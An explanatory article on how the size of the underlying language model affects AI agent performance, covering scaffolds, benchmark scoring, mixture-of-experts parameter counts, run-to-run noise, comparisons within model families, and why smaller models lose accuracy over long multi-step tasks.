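# Language model size, agent performance, and the cost of research on frontier agents

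## What are an agent, a scaffold and the size of a model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, receives the results and acts again. The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the program around the model that supplies the tools, keeps the record and determines when to stop. Agents now write software, search the web and do office tasks, and researchers study what they can do and how they fail. Much of that research needs large models, because an agent with the same scaffold often performs much worse with a smaller model, and most researchers can use the largest models only by paying for each use. The link between model size and agent performance therefore affects who can do the research and who can check it.

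### A bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts, a file of login code. The agent takes four turns. First, the scaffold sends the model standing instructions, a description of every tool and the user's request. The model's reply contains a request to run the tests. A model only produces text, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the output, which shows three failures, to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of the login file and its tests. On the third, it sends an edit and a request to rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth reply describes the fix in a sentence and contains no tool request, so the scaffold stops.

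A complete attempt like this one is called a rollout, or sometimes a trial or trajectory. A rollout can end because the model has finished or because the scaffold has reached a set limit on turns or spending. A limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped this one before the edit.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the whole history has to fit inside it. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple scaffold resends the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds *t* tokens, the history after *n* turns is *nt* tokens long, but the model has processed *tn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. Thirty turns of 1,000 tokens produce a history of 30,000 tokens and require the model to process 465,000. Real rollouts are about that long. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason,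 Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on bug-fixing tasks, which used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or roughly 430,000 tokens and 31 calls per rollout.

A scaffold can be very small. The agent class of mini-SWE-agent, built by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, takes about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*. It gives the model only a command line and appends every step to the history without ever trimming it. Larger scaffolds summarise old history when the window fills up, store notes, hand subtasks to other models or block dangerous commands. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, how the loop advances, how the model's requests become actions, what the system stores, and how it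 checks the results. In the paper's account, the model proposes actions and the harness, or scaffold, executes them. The agent is the two together, so its score always measures both.

### How a benchmark scores a rollout

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each. SWE-bench Verified, the one that comes up most often for coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. After the rollout, a separate program runs the project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks no others. The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete their task.

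Tests of this kind check the state the agent leaves behind rather than its account of the work. In a flight-booking task, for example, the grader looks for the reservation in the database, even if the agent's final message confirms the booking. Where no such check exists, as with a research report, a second language model usually grades the work against written criteria, and people need to check its grades occasionally. Some benchmarks give partial credit for completing some of the steps in a workflow.

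The scoring rules also have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI had already concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measures software development ability. Scores also depend on the computer used to run the benchmark. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the least and the most resources. A difference of two or three points between models on any of these benchmarks may therefore not be due to size.

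### What counts as size

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its size is how many of them it has. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A closed model stays on its provider's machines. Researchers use it through an API, an interface that lets a scaffold send text to the model and receive its reply. The provider charges for every token sent and received. Many researchers also use APIs for open-weight models, because the largest ones do not fit on hardware that a university group is likely to own.

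A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so a single parameter count describes its size. Most of the largest open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. *MELINOE* (2026) lists Mixtral 8x7B, the standard example, at 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters, with two of eight experts used for each token. If *s* is the size of the part that every token uses and *e* is the size of one expert across all layers, both in billions of parameters, then *s* + 8*e* = 46.7 and *s* + 2*e* = 12.9, so each expert has about 5.6 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.6 billion.

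Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory depends on the total, because the router may select any expert for any token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mixtral as needing the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one. Newer models have a much higher ratio of total to active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the published description of a Chinese open-weight model, reports 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts selected per token. Even at four bits per parameter, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory.

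Which of the two is the better measure of size for an agent is not settled. The developer Qwen published scores for three models of its Qwen3.5 generation, and they point in no single direction:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 72.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 69.2 | 40.5 |
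| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 72.0 | 49.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the models rank in order of active parameters, though the top two are practically tied. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model with the most total parameters scores clearly highest, but neither count matches the full ranking. Some evidence from outside agent research favours total parameters as the measure of size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. Two mixture-of-experts models had error rates between those expected of a dense model of their active size and one of their total size, and closer to the latter. This is a hint at most, because reading a fact out of a network is very different from fixing a bug over thirty turns.

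For most closed models, nobody outside the company knows either number. Studies of these models use price or tier instead, where tier is a model's place in its company's range (GPT-5 is above GPT-5 mini, for instance). Tiers rank one company's models at one date, but they don't show how much those models differ in size or how they compare with another company's. Price depends on the provider's pricing decisions as well as the cost of running the model, so a hundredfold difference in price is not evidence of a hundredfold difference in parameters.

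### What changes along with size

When a large model beats a small one, the two usually differ in several other ways.

Release date is probably the most misleading of these. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the flagship of the previous generation with almost fifteen times the parameters, scored 76.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the newer, smaller model led 59.3 to 52.5. The difference in release date hides the effect of size here, but it will exaggerate that effect when an old small model is compared with a new large one.

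Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial learning from text, can teach a model to use tools without adding parameters. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model with extra training for coding agents. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in that extra training, the original solved 23.9% of SWE-bench Verified and the retrained version solved 34.4%. The gain depended on temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Both figures come from the temperatures that the models' developers recommend. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, the retrained version solved 19.2%, less than the original's 22.3%.

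Many models also let the user set reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it acts. A comparison between a small model at full effort and a large one at low effort can't isolate the effect of size. More effort also doesn't reliably improve performance. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and accuracy fell in most of the runs where they raised the effort.

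Numerical precision is easier to overlook because the parameter count in a model's name stays the same when each parameter is stored in fewer bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but loses some detail. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists one model at 55.6 gigabytes as released and 16.8 gigabytes in a version reduced to about four bits per parameter. Kapoor and colleagues found that services which resell access to many models may, by default, serve different precisions under one name, and that some providers replace a model's parameters without notice. Two laboratories that report results under the same model name can therefore have tested different models.

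Models also differ in how well they use long contexts. A long context window lets a model accept more text, but the model may not use it well. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Qwen's models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters scored 66.1 and 66.9, but its 35-billion-parameter model, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 58.5. An agent's history grows at every turn, so this weakness could easily be mistaken for poor planning.

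Isolating the effect of size would take repeated runs of two models that differ in size but share a family, generation, post-training, effort and precision, in one scaffold on the same tasks. Published scores rarely meet these conditions. Kapoor and colleagues used nine benchmarks, and earlier work had tested four or more of their models in a common scaffold on only two of them. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot AI's table compares Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own scaffold with rival models in three other scaffolds. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model on one of their leaderboards in mini-SWE-agent, but they warn that results from the scaffold's first and second major versions are not necessarily comparable.

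Testing two models in the same scaffold can still favour one of them and badly understate what the other can do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, which has 32 billion parameters, and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion, scored almost the same in R2E-Gym (34.4% and 34.9%). In the team's own minimal scaffold, the models scored 31.4% and 63.5%.

### Why one run is a noisy measurement

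The same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times over all 500 tasks, and the score varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, because rounding and the way a server groups requests still produce small differences. Two rollouts of one task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and from then on the model is continuing from a different text in each. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of simulated user feedback for web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0, counting only first attempts, before any feedback. Scores on a single task can vary widely. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scored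 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Three measures describe this spread. Pass@1 is the average chance of solving a task in one attempt, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and under 1% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together, so there must be many tasks that the agent nearly always solves, many that it nearly never solves, and some where the result varies by chance from one attempt to the next.

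The remedy is to repeat runs, and small differences need many repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Many papers report only one run per task, while the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), requires at least five.

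Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also came close to the ideal comparison of sizes. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts which airline flights will leave late, then scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in the same three scaffolds, with 52 runs per combination of model and scaffold. The larger model's programs scored 0.0091 higher on average, about seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. But scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0107. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.015, so the larger model's average lead is only 0.6 of that standard deviation. In their data, the smaller model scored higher in 28% of such pairs. The lead was also more than twice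 as large in one scaffold as in the other two, and the study tested only one task.

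## How much worse does the same agent do on a smaller model?

Early tests of agents suggested a far larger gap between big and small models than the flight-delay study found. One was AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. An average task takes 9.8 calls to the apps and about 50 lines of code (*ProST*, 2025). *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano et al., 2026) lists four of the original scores on the 168 standard test tasks. GPT-4o completed 48.8% of them, Llama-3-70B 20.8%, DeepSeek-Coder 33B 7.1% and Mistral 7B none.

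These scores fall as the models get smaller, assuming that GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, is the largest. They also fall as the models get older. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Llama 3 in April 2024, DeepSeek-Coder in November 2023 and Mistral 7B in September 2023. The models also come from four different companies, and DeepSeek-Coder specializes in programming, so the table can't show how much of the 49-point fall is due to size. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, completed nine tasks (5.4%) when McClendon and colleagues tested it, while Mistral 7B completed none.

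Even the 5.4% depends heavily on the set-up. Another team tested the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the same tasks and got a baseline nearly three times as high, 15.0% averaged over four attempts. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of attempts, but an average over four attempts has the same expected value as a single attempt. The set-ups probably differed in some other way. For instance, McClendon's team cut the context window to 12,000 tokens so that the model would fit on one GPU.

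### GPT-5 and its smaller versions

Comparing models that one company released together removes most of the risk of mistaking the effect of a model's age for the effect of its size. In August 2025, the SWE-bench maintainers compared GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, running all three in mini-SWE-agent at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini scored about 5 percentage points below GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers roughly estimated that GPT-5 nano performed half as well as GPT-5.

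The gaps were much wider in *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same three models on 127 tasks in five environments: a folder of files, a database, a web browser, the code-hosting site GitHub and the note-taking service Notion. A typical task is to set up automatic code checks for a GitHub project or build a weekend plan from tagged notes, and a script checks the result. Each model attempted every task four times in the same minimal scaffold, and attempts averaged 16 turns. GPT-5 completed 52.6% of the tasks, GPT-5 mini 27.4% and GPT-5 nano 6.3%. In the older GPT-4.1 family, the scores for the corresponding sizes were 8.1%, 3.9% and zero.

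GPT-5 mini was thus about 5 points behind GPT-5 on one benchmark and 25 points behind on the other. Its deficit also varied within MCPMark:

| Environment | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | Input tokens per task (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database (PostgreSQL) | 76.2% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 113,000 |
| Files | 57.5% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 216,000 |
| Notion | 42.0% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 375,000 |
| GitHub | 47.8% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 660,000 |
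| Web browser | 43.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 1,807,000 |

GPT-5 mini achieved 81% of GPT-5's score on the database tasks but only 28% in the browser. Across the five environments, this share falls almost steadily the more text GPT-5 processed. The pattern fits the idea that small models struggle with long histories, though five environments with 21 to 30 tasks each are too few to establish a rule. Wu and colleagues suggest a different reason why models do worse in some environments, which is that local services are easier to simulate, so developers can collect more training data for a database than for GitHub or Notion. This doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's results in the browser, which they count as a local service.

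Reasoning effort also changed the gap. At low effort, GPT-5 scored 46.9% and GPT-5 mini 8.3%, a gap of almost 39 points. At high effort, the scores were 51.6% and 30.3%, a gap of 21 points. A research group that chose low effort to save money would have measured a gap nearly twice as large. GPT-5 nano gained almost nothing from extra effort and stayed between 4% and 7% at every setting.

The gap also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. GPT-5 solved 68.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and GPT-5 mini solved 45.7%, or two thirds as many. When all four attempts had to succeed, GPT-5 solved 33.9% and GPT-5 mini 9.5%, just over a quarter as many. A small model may therefore be good enough for a researcher who needs a few successful rollouts to study, but much too weak if the agent has to work nearly every time.

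Very hard benchmarks are poor at measuring differences between weaker models. Wu and colleagues left out open-weight models of 100 billion parameters or fewer because they judged the tasks too difficult for those models, and they acknowledge that this limits the benchmark's use in developing smaller models. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is only 4 points, but GPT-4.1 scored only 8%, so there was little room for a larger gap.

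### Gaps between models of known size

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many parameters GPT-5 mini has, so we can't tell from these results how much worse an agent does when its model is half the size. Open-weight models allow a rough estimate. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trained web-research agents called AgentFounder with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on research benchmarks was 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9%, respectively. Accuracy rose by about 6 points for each doubling of total parameters, both from 1 to 4 billion and from 4 to 30 billion.

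The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If the 4-billion-parameter model is dense, as Qwen's own model of that size is, it uses more parameters per token than the larger model, yet it scored 16 points lower. This is a second hint, after the study of safety probes, that total parameters are a better measure of size than parameters used per token, though three models from one laboratory are too few to be sure.

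Su and colleagues also tested two general-purpose Qwen3 models that they had not retrained, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Both had the same five tools, including web search, a page reader and a Python interpreter. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research to answer, the smaller model scored 35.9% and the larger 45.6%. The smaller model trailed by 13 to 16 points on three other web-research benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are very hard to find online, the smaller model scored 0.5% and the larger 2.3%, so both failed almost every question.

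### Longer work: training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent one GPU, up to ten hours and a small base model, meaning one without post-training. The agent has to find data and write training code to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, such as school mathematics or function calling (producing correctly formatted requests to a tool). A full run covers all seven tests with each of four base models, for a total of 28 rollouts.

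Running in Claude Code, Anthropic's large model, Opus, outscored its medium model, Sonnet, in two successive releases. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.4%. In the previous release, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%. These scores overstate what the agents achieved, especially the weaker ones, because the base models averaged 7.5% before any agent had worked on them. Measured from that average, Opus 4.6 added 15.7 points and Sonnet 4.6 added 8.9, while Opus 4.5 added 9.6 and Sonnet 4.5 added 2.4, a quarter as much.

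These gaps are uncertain because each Sonnet figure comes from a single run. The Opus figures are averages of three runs, and the three runs of Opus 4.5 had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The ranking also changes from test to test. Models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling, against 23.8% for those trained by Sonnet 4.6. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, Sonnet's models averaged 42.4% and Opus's 24.7%.

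In the same study, changing the release or the scaffold made about as much difference as changing the tier. Sonnet 4.6 scored within a point of Opus 4.5, so one new release roughly made up for one tier. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. That 12-point drop is larger than either of the gaps between Opus and Sonnet.

### The fall depends on the task

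*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of Sol (large), Terra (medium) and Luna (small), provides the most varied set of comparisons within a recent model family. OpenAI released the three models together in July 2026 and reported scores for all of them, so differences in age and testing method should be small.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
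| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 88.8 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 90.4 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 62.6 | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 |
| KernelGen | Writing fast low-level code for AI chips | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 |
| GeneBench Pro | Long analyses of genetic data | 28.7 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
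| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules of unfamiliar games | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Luna achieved at least 92% of Sol's score on the first three benchmarks, less than 40% on KernelGen and GeneBench Pro, and about 2% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were also close (64.6, 63.4 and 62.7), but many of its tasks are broken, which may hide a difference between the models.

Task length alone doesn't explain which rows are steep. Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 fields, and GeneBench Pro both have long tasks, but Agents' Last Exam has one of the flattest rows in the table and GeneBench Pro has one of the steepest. How closely a task resembles the model's training may matter more. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train their models on office work and ordinary programming, and less reason to train them on unfamiliar games. OpenAI's announcement includes no experiment that could test this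 guess.

How the medium model compares with the large and small ones also varies. On OpenAI's internal test of debugging research systems, Terra almost matched Sol (67.8 against 68.3), while Luna scored only 50.8. Similarly, on a reduced version of PostTrainBench, Terra scored 51.5, Sol 50.3 and Luna 29.6. On Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, Terra and Luna tied just below Sol. A medium model can substitute well for the large one on some tasks where the small one can't, but identifying those tasks requires testing all three.

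Small differences in the table aren't very reliable. OpenAI gives Sol's score on Agents' Last Exam as 52.7 in its results table and 53.6 in the announcement's text. The discrepancy is almost 40% of the gap between Sol and Luna.

How Luna compares with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, also depends on the task. Luna scored higher on Agents' Last Exam (50.3 against 46.9) but lower on ExploitBench (33.2 against 47.9) and KernelGen (22.4 against 29.3). Newer small models have therefore overtaken older large ones sooner in some kinds of work than in others.

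### Small models on a saturated benchmark

The best models solve almost all of SWE-bench Verified, so it no longer measures the gap between models well. Vals AI, a company that tests models, kept a leaderboard for the benchmark and ran nearly all the models on it in mini-SWE-agent. By September 1, 2026, three models had passed 96%: Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI then stopped adding new models for this reason.

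Several smaller models were close behind. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95.4%, GPT-5.6 Luna 93.0% and GLM 5.3 Flash 92.0%, all of them far above GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI flagship, at 78.2%. The leaderboard also divides the tasks by how long they take a person, which shows where the smaller models lose ground. In each cell below, the larger model's score comes first:

| Models | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
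|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol / Luna | 96.2 / 93.0 | 97 / 96 | 95 / 92 | 98 / 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro / Flash | 96.4 / 88.8 | 97 / 91 | 95 / 87 | 100 / 90 |
| GLM 5.3 / GLM 5.3 Flash | 95.4 / 92.0 | 97 / 93 | 95 / 92 | 90 / 83 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4 Nano | 78.2 / 69.8 | 88 / 81 | 76 / 68 | 50 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Haiku 4.5 | 76.4 / 66.6 | 88 / 82 | 75 / 62 | 40 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | 97.0 / 79.6 | 98 / 84 | 97 / 77 | 90 / 76 |

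In the first five pairs, the gap is wider on tasks of one to four hours than on those under 15 minutes. The overall score mostly conceals this, because 91% of the tasks take an hour or less. The longest group in the table has only 42 tasks, however, and the 12 points between Sol and Luna there amount to five tasks. (Another three tasks take more than four hours, which is too few to say anything about.)

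The last pair suggests that small models haven't caught up everywhere. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17 points lower than Opus 5 and was far behind even on the shortest tasks. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with size, since two models with the same version number may not have been released together or trained similarly.

Such gaps are uncertain even with the same scaffold, because different testers get different results. Vals AI measured a gap of 8.2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, while SWE-bench's maintainers had found about 5. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Vals AI measured 9.8 points. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the maintainers' scores as 76.8% for Opus and 70.0% for Haiku, a gap of 6.8 points. Scores vary so much between runs that a difference of about 3 points between two measurements of the same gap is not surprising. We can therefore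 learn almost nothing from the 0.8-point gap between Sol and Terra.

### When the larger model does not win

Sometimes the smaller model scores higher. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 86.0% and the larger Qwen 3.8 Max 85.6%, a difference of two tasks. Inkling Small scored 82.2% and the larger Inkling 77.6%, a gap that is less likely to be chance. On SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro 56.5%. But on Vals AI, Flash scored 75.0% and Pro 76.4%, so the two are best treated as tied.

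A more serious challenge to the importance of size comes from a study of how agents fail. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 rollouts by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten office-style tasks. The tasks involved creating folders, copying lines out of long files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. All three models had the same 29 tools, the same temperature and a limit of 20 turns. Their scores on the full benchmark from which Roig drew these tasks, along with that of an older DeepSeek model, were:

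| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 32 billion | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 92.2% |

Roig argues that size alone does not predict how well a model works as an agent, and points out that Llama 4 Maverick was only marginally better than Granite 4 Small on some tasks. Across the whole benchmark, however, Maverick led by 16 points. The two DeepSeek models are much better evidence for Roig's claim. They have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet their scores are almost 33 points apart, and the older one barely beat a model about a twentieth of its size. Roig attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Size can't explain the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much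 of it came from reinforcement learning and how much from any other changes in training between the two releases.

Granite's failures were also very uneven. It succeeded in 58 of 60 rollouts that involved creating files and folders, but in only 3 of 90 that involved spreadsheets. In the spreadsheet tasks, it usually read the file and guessed the totals, although it had a tool for running Python and could have calculated them exactly. In one database task, it guessed the names of tables instead of looking them up and succeeded in 13 of 30 rollouts. When instructed to look up the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30. A low average score can therefore come from a few recurring mistakes, some of them easy to correct, rather than from weakness at everything.

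AgentFounder is another case of a smaller model beating larger ones. The 30-billion-parameter version averaged 48.9% in Su and colleagues' comparison, ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 at 43.0% and Kimi K2, another much larger model, at 29.6%. AgentFounder had extra training for web research, and the team took many of the other models' scores from published reports, so the scaffolds were not all the same. DeepSeek V3.1 also scored higher on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, by 49.2% to 43.3%. The result is compatible with the 28-point rise from the smallest AgentFounder model to the largest. Larger models did much better than smaller ones with similar training, but a large enough difference in training outweighed a difference in size.

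### When "degrades sharply" is a fair description

Percentage points are a poor way to compare drops in score on easy and hard benchmarks, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Sol and Luna are only 3.2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but Luna failed 35 tasks to Sol's 19, a large difference for someone who has to deal with the failures.

Odds, the number of successes per failure, partly correct for this. For a success rate *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). On MCPMark, the odds were 1.11 for GPT-5 and 0.38 for GPT-5 mini, a ratio of 2.9. On SWE-bench Verified, the Vals AI scores of 69.0% and 60.8% give odds of 2.23 and 1.55, a ratio of 1.4. The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini was steeper on MCPMark even when measured in odds, so the lack of room at the top of SWE-bench Verified doesn't account for the difference.

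"Degrades sharply" fairly describes the smallest models in a family on tasks that the largest model often fails. GPT-5 nano completed less than an eighth as many MCPMark tasks as GPT-5, and Luna scored far below Sol at writing chip code and exploiting software flaws. The phrase also fits some medium-tier models when they have to succeed every time or when reasoning effort is low, as GPT-5 mini's results show.

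The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, don't do much worse than Sol on well-established coding benchmarks or on the professional workflows in Agents' Last Exam. Terra scored at most about 2 points below Sol on Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, and Luna at most about 4 points below. Even a large gap between models from different companies or years doesn't show that an agent does much worse because its model is smaller.

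## Why do smaller models fail at long tasks?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. To find where this chance falls to some level *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), or

*n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

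A model's horizon length at success level *s* is the number of steps it can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to *s*. At *s* = 0.5, a model that gets 95% of steps right has a horizon of about 14 steps, a model at 99% has about 69, and a model at 99.9% has about 693. If *p* is the fraction of steps a model gets right, this horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Models at 99% and 99.9% score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the better model's horizon is ten times as long.

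Small differences in accuracy per step can produce large differences in success per task. Attempts on MCPMark averaged 16 turns. If each turn counts as one step, GPT-5's success rate of 52.6% corresponds to 96.1% accuracy per turn, GPT-5 mini's 27.4% to 92.2%, and GPT-5 nano's 6.3% to 84.1%. A difference of about four points per turn roughly halves the success rate. The per-turn figures assume, incorrectly, that accuracy is constant and that agents never repair mistakes.

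### Long sums with no planning

A small model might also fail a long task because it plans badly or lacks knowledge it needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task designed to rule out both causes. Each model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model receives one word, adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

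The team tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They ran each model 100 times, without letting it reason before answering. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns than the smaller ones. The gains from size showed no sign of levelling off, though three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law.

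Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns. If *p* is constant, a horizon of 15 turns means about 95.5% accuracy per turn, which is well below near-perfect accuracy. Some of the drop after the first turn is probably because the total starts at zero, so the first turn tests only whether the model can look up a number. The team found that models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and fell further when they also had to look up the numbers.

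A few errors were about format. Qwen3-8B often wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer, and the team counted this as a mistake. For the other models, format errors were too rare to explain the results.

Nobody knows exactly why larger models last longer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits that do the same calculation, whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many replies from Gemma3-12B. Voting helped only slightly and did not make the model as reliable as a larger one.

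### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later replies wrong.

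With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But all of these models did worse as the team planted more errors in the history, an effect the team named self-conditioning. Greater size did not reduce this effect and, if anything, made it stronger. The team explains that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones.

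However, self-conditioning can't explain why smaller models have shorter horizons in this experiment. A horizon ends at the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to copy. The larger models have longer horizons because they make fewer errors on a clean history. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, especially for whether an agent can still recover.

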